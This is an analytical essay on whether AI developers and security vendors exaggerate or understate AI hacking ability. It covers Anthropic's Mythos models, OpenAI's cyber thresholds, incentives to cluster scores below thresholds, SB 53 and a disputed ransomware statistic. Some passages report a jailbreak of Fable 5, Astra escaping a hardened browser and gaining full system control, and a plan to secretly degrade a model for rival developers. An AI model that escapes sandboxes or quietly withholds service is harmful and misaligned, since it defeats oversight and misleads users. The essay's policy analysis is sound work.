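The closeness of the dates is still weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated, because a company that raises money this often will have a funding round or a filing near almost any launch. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, and draft announcements leaked in March already contained warnings of serious cybersecurity risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had therefore planned the warning before the leak drew attention to the model, though the drafts were themselves publicity material.

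By November, investors also had much better information than the April announcement. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Investing News Network's *Anthropic Starts Marketing Shares Ahead of IPO* (2026). That growth could explain the valuation without Mythos. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which took part in the private sale, had been Glasswing partners since April and could judge Mythos for themselves. However, Google and Microsoft also had other reasons to invest, because they sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

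Little evidence suggests that investors value danger for its own sake. Anthropic's prospectus has 94 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that its models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning was unlikely to be a boast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* reported that hacking incidents involving AI agents had raised concern about the share sale but did not seem to have discouraged prospective investors. It also reported that OpenAI had postponed its offering, so an imminent share sale can't explain the Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber, although private investors may respond to the rating.

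### Influence over rules

If a company convinces lawmakers that advanced models are dangerous, the lawmakers may require developers to test models, secure them and control who uses them. A large company that already does these things would pay little extra, while a small competitor would have to pay for all of them. Developers of open-weight models would be even worse off because they can't control what people do with a downloaded copy.

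Anthropic used the Mythos launch to argue for common standards. It invited other AI developers to help set them, planned recommendations that might cover "standards for regulated industries", and suggested an independent body could eventually take over the work. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Lawmakers who accepted this forecast would have a reason to regulate those companies before they caught up.

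AI companies have a real incentive to report strong hacking ability if doing so leads to rules that burden their competitors, but there is little evidence that Anthropic has gained this way. The June executive order asked developers to share models voluntarily, so it placed no obligation on rivals. The June export controls, the first binding restriction on a Mythos-class model, applied to Anthropic itself. Anyone arguing that Anthropic exaggerated its findings to burden competitors would need to identify a rule that Anthropic sought and show that it would burden them more than Anthropic.

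Anthropic's rules for its own products are a better example of a safety argument that disadvantages competitors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version of its Mythos-class model for general use, it planned to secretly make the model less useful to people developing advanced language models. It wrote that it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later changed the policy so that such requests go to an older model and the user is told. The policy limited only what rivals could do with Anthropic's product, so Stratechery goes too far in concluding that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building these models at all. The case concerns AI research rather than hacking, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to act on a safety argument in a way that favoured its own business.

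### Standing with governments

Officials want early warning of new threats and need companies that can explain them. Anthropic wrote in April that it had been discussing the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos Preview with US officials. It called such abilities another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and offered to help governments assess the risks. An official who accepts this argument has reason to consult the company, buy from it and support its growth.

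Anthropic particularly needed goodwill in 2026 because it had been in a dispute with the Department of War, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had insisted on stricter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A model that could find flaws in every major operating system gave the government a reason to keep working with the company.

The benefits have been mixed so far. In June, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in collaboration with the US government (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Three days later, the government cited national security and issued an export control directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

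### A sincere safety mission

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely. People who join a company out of concern for safety want the public to know about dangerous capabilities, and a finding of strong hacking ability supports the warnings they have made for years. It also brings the company recruits and public support, and makes its staff feel that their caution was justified.

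Stratechery argues that Anthropic's safety explanations are effective because the company believes them. It says researchers join the company to build very powerful AI while taking the dangers seriously, and the policies that follow from this belief also happen to be good for business. This is more plausible than the theory that Anthropic invents dangers to sell software. In the autumn, while the company was preparing its share offering, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI progress must slow down. If he cared only about the share price, he would probably not have told prospective shareholders this.

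Sincere researchers are less likely to lie, but they can still be biased. Those who think the public is too complacent may favour alarming results and wording, and they may be less likely to notice this than people who exaggerate deliberately.

### The revenue that Anthropic gave up

The best argument against a commercial explanation of the Mythos warning is that withholding a model costs money. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is credible because it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Suppose a general release would have earned Anthropic an extra profit R over the months of restriction, and the publicity from withholding the model was worth B. A company that privately thought the model harmless would gain from withholding it only if B were larger than R. If R is very large, bluffing makes no sense and the warning is probably sincere, though it could still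 be mistaken.

The argument therefore depends on how much profit Anthropic gave up. If it had idle computers, it gave up nearly everything Mythos Preview could have earned beyond running costs. If its computers were already busy with paying customers, switching some to Mythos would have lost revenue from other models, so it gave up only the difference. Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model before Fable 5. If Mythos also needed five times as much computing power per token, switching computers from Opus to Mythos would have brought in no extra revenue, and the restriction would have cost Anthropic almost nothing.

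There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) described growing suspicion that the company couldn't handle the demand for Mythos, at a time when its services had become known for being unreliable. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The public had access to a Mythos-class model for only three days of that period, so customers were evidently buying large amounts of its other models. In the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on general sale, Anthropic made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing power bought under short-term contracts.

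Anthropic also gave cost as a reason to wait in drafts that leaked in March. It called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and wrote that it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder. Nine weeks after the April launch, Anthropic released Fable 5 at a price 60% below that of Mythos Preview. The April announcement did not mention running costs among the reasons for restricting the model, and Lee reports that Anthropic has attributed the restriction purely to safety. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the drafts. Safety may well have been the main reason, but the company had at least one other.

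The product was also unfinished because Anthropic was still building the safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that it didn't have safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, and an Anthropic product manager said the company now had more confidence in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The two statements are compatible because Fable 5 doesn't give the public Mythos-level hacking ability. It blocks high-risk cyber requests, and in most cases Opus 4.8 answers them instead. If blocking was good enough in June, the length of the delay depended partly on how long the blocking system took to build, and Anthropic could make the model cheaper to run during the same weeks.

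A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the terms of Project Glasswing. A company trying to earn the most from limited computing power could have sold Mythos Preview to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic instead limited it to cybersecurity, chose partners that maintain critical software, and gave away much of the usage. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the careful release. The terms fit that explanation well, but they would also suit a company that wanted to impress large customers.

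Anthropic's internal records could settle most of the remaining questions:

| What outsiders would need to know | Evidence that safety was the main reason | Evidence that cost or an unfinished product was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity in April 2026 | Anthropic could have served many more customers | Wider sales would have displaced other paying customers |
| What delayed general release | A cheaper version was ready, but the safeguards were not | The safeguards were ready, but the model was still too expensive to run |
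| Customers that Anthropic turned away | It had capacity for them but feared misuse | They met its security requirements, but it had no capacity for them |
| The original release plan | Hacking tests led Anthropic to cancel a general release | Anthropic had planned a limited release before it ran the tests |

Anthropic's treatment of later models favours the safety explanation. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so running costs can't explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos 5.2. The company doesn't seem to have restricted access in order to charge more for it, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched in June at the same price. Since October it has also required security teams to apply for the full cyber capabilities of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are outside the Mythos class.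 Most likely, cost and unfinished safeguards both helped delay the general release in spring 2026, and concern about misuse is the main reason the public still can't use the model's full hacking ability.

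## What AI companies risk by reporting strong hacking ability

An AI company that reports that its model is good at hacking may have to delay the model's release, pay for extra safeguards and turn customers away. Some of these burdens come from the company's own safety framework, and others from governments, watchdogs and courts. They give the company a reason to report less than it found, although courts can punish it for that too.

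### What the thresholds trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

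| Rating | What OpenAI's framework requires |
|---|---|
| Below High | None of the safeguards below |
| High | Security controls to protect the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

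A small difference in ability can therefore make a large difference in cost. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group also weighs other evidence, so the score alone doesn't determine the rating. This lets experts correct for a bad test, but they could also use it to justify the rating that suits the company.

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level, called an alert threshold, below what it calls a critical capability level. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold. Google loses little by admitting this, because passing it leads to a closer assessment rather than the full set of safeguards. The incentive to understate a model's ability arises at the critical level, where the full safeguards apply.

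Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, sets formal thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and automated research, but not for cyber capability. Anthropic decides on cyber safeguards model by model. It therefore had no cyber threshold to stay below when it reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 Firefox exploits. But outsiders also have no published cyber standard to hold the company to.

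### Why scores might cluster below a threshold

Suppose a company tests an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100, and each point it reports brings 1 unit of benefit in sales and reputation. If it reports 70 or more, it must adopt safeguards and accept delays that reduce its total benefit by 15 units. Suppose also that it can report less than the true score without anyone noticing, for instance by testing half-heartedly, but cannot report more.

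A company with a true score of 75 gets 75 − 15 = 60 if it reports truthfully and 69 if it reports 69. In general, a company whose true score s is 70 or above gets s − 15 if it reports truthfully, so it does better by reporting 69 when s − 15 < 69, that is, when s < 84.

| True score | Value of reporting truthfully | Value of reporting 69 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | Not possible | 60 |
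| 70 | 55 | 69 | 69 |
| 83 | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| 84 | 69 | 69 | Either |
| 90 | 75 | 69 | 90 |

If all companies behaved like this, those with true scores from 70 to 83 would report 69 instead. If true scores were spread evenly, 69 would then be reported 15 times as often as 68. Economists have found a similar pattern in tax records, where reported incomes cluster just below the thresholds for higher taxes.

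Penalties and publicity both change this prediction. Suppose understating carries an expected penalty P, the chance of detection multiplied by the damage. Reporting 69 is then worth 69 − P, and companies with true scores above 84 − P report truthfully. A penalty of 5 narrows the range of understated scores to 70–78, and a penalty above 14 eliminates it. With no penalty, if a dangerous-sounding rating brings in business worth 10, crossing the threshold causes a net loss of only 5, and only companies with scores of 70 to 73 gain by understating. If the publicity is worth more than 15, a company gains by crossing the threshold, and one with a true score of 68 has a reason to exaggerate.

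Published data aren't enough to test the prediction. Companies use different scales and keep changing their tests, and OpenAI's system cards discuss its cyber thresholds without spelling out the cut-offs. There are also too few models. Even with 20 comparable scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the range from 70 to 83 would be empty about 5% of the time if every company reported honestly. Some honest scores will also fall just below a threshold, because a company whose models improve steadily will often have one there before a later model crosses it.

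A better test would compare each company's score with the score outsiders get when they put equal effort into testing the same version of the model. If companies understate capability to avoid crossing thresholds, outsiders' scores should exceed the companies' scores most for models the companies rated just below a threshold. Companies could make this test possible by filing their thresholds with an outside body before testing and later handing over the results of every run.

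### OpenAI's record

In November 2025 OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for cyber capability, although it was the most capable model at hacking that the company had released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model missed the company's thresholds on both capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench. Irregular's outside tests supported the rating, since the model solved none of six hard challenges, while the older GPT-5 had solved one. Those scores may be too low, because Irregular had not made full use of compaction, a method that lets the model keep working on tasks too long for its memory. OpenAI disclosed this limitation. It also predicted that its models would soon pass the High threshold, which suggests that it was not trying to hide how close they were.

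OpenAI also rated the next Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High, saying its performance was not consistent enough. It then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 because this was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

| Model | Cyber Range, 11 older scenarios | Cyber Range, all 15 scenarios | CVE-Bench | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 82% | 60% | Below 87% | Below High |
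| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 53% | 87% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 80% | 90% | Treated as High |

OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure consistency, running 34 challenges three times each. The difference between 87% and 90% is therefore about three successes in 102 runs, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also found no material difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex in capture-the-flag exercises. Cyber Range is better evidence of a real improvement, since GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex only 8. Irregular's tests are evidence against one, since the general GPT-5.2 model, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, although Irregular used a different harness for each.

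GPT-5.2-Codex fits the clustering prediction, because it seems to have landed barely below the threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex does not. OpenAI couldn't tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold, and rated it High anyway. A company that cared only about avoiding the consequences of a High rating would have rated it lower. Few outsiders could have objected, because the model had failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks.

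One explanation is that a High rating no longer caused OpenAI much difficulty. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. By February it had spent months building the safeguards. The safeguards also caused customers little inconvenience, because logged-in users kept access to the advanced cyber abilities by default, and only frequent users of the riskier ones had to verify their identity.

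This suggests that a threshold could distort ratings even when every score is accurate. If a company tends to conclude that a model might be High only once the safeguards are ready, its ratings will lag behind its models' abilities. To check whether this happened at OpenAI, one could compare internal records of when staff first suspected High capability and when they finished the safeguards.

Harder tests can also delay a rating. When OpenAI added four scenarios to Cyber Range, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score fell from 82% to 60%. OpenAI had good reason to add them, since its models were solving most of the older scenarios and the Safety Advisory Group had asked for more difficult tests. GPT-5.3-Codex still met the threshold on the harder set.

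A Critical rating looked much more disruptive, because the framework calls for a halt to development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI published details of only a few. OpenAI could have used that word to argue for a High rating, but it chose the higher one, which is the opposite of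 what the clustering prediction implies for a borderline case.

The rating burdened OpenAI less than the word "halt" implies. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring the model whenever it uses tools takes significant computing power. OpenAI also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and warned other customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate tasks. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, but that was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra, and not to the rating.

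OpenAI also has a lot of control over how long the halt after a Critical rating lasts, because the halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides what is adequate. If it expected to meet its own standard within weeks, it had much less reason to understate Astra's ability than the framework's wording suggests.

### Moving the threshold

A company can avoid the penalty for an honest score by raising the threshold. In the worked example, a company with a true score of 80 gets 65 by telling the truth and 69 by understating. If it first raises the threshold to 90, it can report 80 and keep 80. Raising the threshold is therefore more tempting than understating the score, unless doing so loses the company more than 11 in trust. Raising the threshold also leaves no false score to discover.

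In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its Preparedness Framework, saying they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objected that High depends on automating attacks. AI might make human attackers far more effective before it can replace them, and a model that did so could still fall below High.

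In the same version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical under the old definition. OpenAI could have finished the rewrite first if it had wanted to use it to keep Astra below Critical. Outsiders can still check whether Astra would have reached any new threshold.

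The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards, while keeping the threshold the same, if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer. This provision makes an honest rating less burdensome for OpenAI, but it also gives the company a reason to overstate what its rivals' models can do.

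### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can act against AI companies in ways that no safety framework mentions. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and announced Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic wrote that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests.

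On 12 June, ten days after an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It responded that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Two months after publicly describing Mythos as unusual, the company had a strong incentive to stress how ordinary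 these results were. The two positions are compatible, because the April claims were about a model without Fable 5's safeguards, while the June statement was about what one narrow technique had extracted from Fable 5.

The investigation that followed mostly supported Anthropic. The Decoder reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could spot the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement did not mention this, which made the incident sound slightly milder than it was. But Anthropic wrote the statement within hours of receiving the order, when the government had given it only verbal evidence. Even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 later produced the same exploit.

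The government eased the controls in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June it allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that officials were wary of making the technology widely available even with Anthropic's limits. Allowing Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, but it is odd if the jailbreak was their only concern, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass.

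The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The company promised to let federal authorities test new models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

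Some observers blamed Anthropic's own publicity for the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", you should expect governments to believe you. His argument has some merit. The flaws shown in the demonstration can't explain the order on their own, because the government left weaker models on the market that could find the same flaws. Officials must have been reacting to something else about Fable 5 or its maker, and Anthropic's account of the underlying model's power is an obvious candidate.

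Kahn reported that some people saw the order as a further attempt to punish Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether it was that or extreme caution about national security. OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with a Critical rating, which suggests that strong claims alone don't lead to a shutdown. By then, however, officials had had three more months to work out how to handle such models.

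The suspension came less than two weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering. Kahn wrote that the suspension might make investors question whether the company could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept singling out its models. The record offering in November suggests the damage didn't last. But a company has to decide what to publish based on the risk it sees at the time, and after June 2026 every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market within hours.

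### The Midas Project's complaint

A company that honestly rates its model's hacking ability can also be accused of ignoring what that rating requires. Nolan (2026) reported one such accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's own framework, a High cyber rating required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January.

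OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed.

The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability, and the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses is absent. But it could have amended the framework before the launch, and instead explained its reading in the system card of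 the model that raised the problem.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to hacking ability and autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking ability because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, and it wrote in the system card that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". If it had applied the more cautious standard to both abilities, it would have had to add the safeguards.

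OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was the first to be rated High for hacking ability, a firmer claim than the system card made. OpenAI may therefore have overstated the model's hacking ability in public while giving too little weight to signs of its autonomy. Both choices were convenient for the company, because the High rating drew attention to the product and a finding of autonomy would have created more work. Together they are better evidence of bias than either is alone, but OpenAI's experts may instead have been more confident in their judgment of the model's autonomy than of its hacking ability. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

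### What SB 53 punishes

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their frameworks. California (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ban isn't limited to reassuring statements, so a company that knowingly exaggerated a catastrophic hacking risk could also violate it. Smaller exaggerations, such as an inflated benchmark score, would probably fall outside it.

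A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This protects honest companies whose tests missed something. It also makes a false rating hard to punish when a company weighed many kinds of evidence to reach it, because a prosecutor would have to show that the overall judgement was unreasonable or insincere.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Legislators reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fines for several violations could total millions, but the bad publicity from an official finding would probably hurt a company more.

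SB 53 also lets companies change their thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a low bar because a company may adopt almost any plan and change it as needed. Still, the requirement lets outsiders see when a threshold has changed. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. Without that duty, the easiest way for them to avoid making a misleading statement about danger would be to say nothing.

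### Investors and lawsuits over safeguards

US securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company could break this law by exaggerating a model's abilities so that it can sell shares at a higher price. In 2024, under related rules for investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. A company could also break the law by hiding test results that showed its model was dangerous. If the model later broke into another firm's systems and the company's share price fell, investors could argue that they had paid too much because they didn't know about the risk.

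Anthropic's legal exposure grew when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Precise claims carry more of this risk than vague ones because courts rarely treat general praise as a statement of fact. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a phrase like "strong cyber capabilities" to a success rate, and that choice would leave readers with less to check.

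The Hugging Face break-in led to legal pressure over safeguards rather than scores. In a multistate letter to OpenAI on 4 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure and isolated. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

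A company's own findings can count against it in a case like this. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, five months before the break-in, and California could cite those ratings as evidence that the company should have foreseen an escape. This gives companies a reason to publish less. But the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents, and a company whose private tests showed more danger than its published rating would also be accused of hiding it. Understating therefore helps a company only if nothing goes wrong, and it is riskier for the most capable models because they can do the most damage if they escape.

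## What security vendors and hired evaluators gain from their findings

Security vendors and hired evaluators supply much of the outside evidence on AI companies' claims, and they have money at stake too. A vendor's sales depend on how dangerous customers think attackers are and which vendor's tools they trust to stop attacks. An evaluator depends on AI companies for fees, access to unreleased models, or both.

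### How a larger threat sells protection

Companies spend more on security when they expect worse attacks, so a vendor that reports a growing threat is also advertising. Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. In Halcyon's survey of security leaders, 91% said recent high-profile ransomware incidents influenced what they bought. While 78% thought AI had made ransomware more effective, only 6% thought it had meaningfully improved their own defences. Halcyon concluded that attackers were winning, but the survey collected opinions, which can't show how many attacks used AI.

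CrowdStrike sponsored a similar survey of 1,100 security leaders, which Gooding (2025) describes in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. In it, 38% of the chief security officers named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern, but the survey offered no evidence of such attacks. These surveys can also be self-reinforcing, because security leaders read vendors' warnings, become worried, and report that worry in the next survey.

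*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, described the weaknesses of such figures by analysing how surveys estimate the money lost to cybercrime. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the average loss rises by $50, and projecting that onto 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Nothing offsets an exaggerated answer, because nobody can report a negative loss. Florêncio and Herley found that one or two answers could account for most of a published estimate.

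Ross Anderson and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), avoided surveys of this kind where they could and estimated each type of crime separately. They were responding to a report by the British government and the security contractor Detica that put the cost to the UK at £27 billion a year. For newer kinds of computer crime, they found that society spent far more on defence than criminals earned. The owners of a network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 made about $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent over $1 billion to prevent spam. The spending wasn't all wasted, since spammers would have earned more without the filters, but the comparison shows that there can be a lot of money in protection even when the crime earns little.

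Vendors also choose which threats to write about, and they write mostly for customers who can pay. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined about 700 threat reports from 2009 to 2019. Only 13% of the commercial reports discussed a targeted threat to civil society, such as activists and journalists, although independent researchers had found many attacks on these groups. If vendors treat AI-assisted attacks the same way, readers would underestimate the danger to people who don't buy security products, even if every report were accurate.

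### The MIT Sloan and Safe Security paper

In April 2025, two researchers from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a group in MIT's business school, published a working paper with two people from the vendor Safe Security, including a co-founder. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" and repeats the figure in its subtitle.

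The exact number was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack those groups made. They don't describe checking individual attacks for signs of AI, so if a group once used a chatbot to translate an email, all of its attacks could count as AI-enabled. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" has the same weakness.

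The total of 2,811 attacks exactly matches the sum of the 2024 figures for ten groups that Siegel and colleagues list elsewhere in the paper. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the share of those ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. It can't be a share of all ransomware attacks, because the total leaves out every other group. The paper lists the remaining two groups, Play and Medusa, under a heading that calls all ten "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

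| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source that the paper cites beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Vendor's account of stopping the group's ransomware |
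| DragonForce | 84 | Vendor's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Vendor's report on the group's alleged use of AI |
| **Eight "AI-enabled" groups** | **2,272** | |
| Play | 340 | Not in the count |
| Medusa | 199 | Not in the count |
| **All ten groups** | **2,811** | |

(Siegel and colleagues swap the BlackBasta and ALPHV figures in one table, which doesn't affect the totals.)

Siegel and colleagues cite government advisories for four groups that together account for 1,707 attacks, three quarters of the supposedly AI-driven total. Gooding points out that none of these advisories mentions AI. The most relevant source is for FunkSec, but that group accounts for under 3% of the 2,811 attacks. Siegel and colleagues also cite a Microsoft article and a public list of attackers thought to use AI, but they give no rule for which groups qualify. They even describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two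 outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. In the body of the paper, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which is fairly close to what they had counted. In the summary, they described AI as driving the attacks. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan then told its members in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers had been able to "determine" that AI powered 80% of ransomware attacks. By September the statistic had reached the trade press, where Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it "isn't theoretical".

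Safe Security had a clear interest in the result because it sells software that measures a company's cyber risk, and the paper recommends AI-driven risk measurement, citing a Safe Security web page in support. Readers could see from the title page that two authors worked for the company, but there were other connections. Safe Security's *About Us* dates its joint research with MIT to 2018 and mentions a $70 million fundraising in 2025. The company has also advertised algorithms "co-developed with MIT", for example in *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE’s Board of Advisors*.

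The MIT group, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, gets most of its research money from member companies. Its *Join Us* page lists annual fees of $45,000 for ordinary members and $120,000 for advisory members, who can take part in research projects "of mutual interest". The page doesn't show whether Safe Security was a member. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. Safe Security's page confirms the joint research but names no board members.

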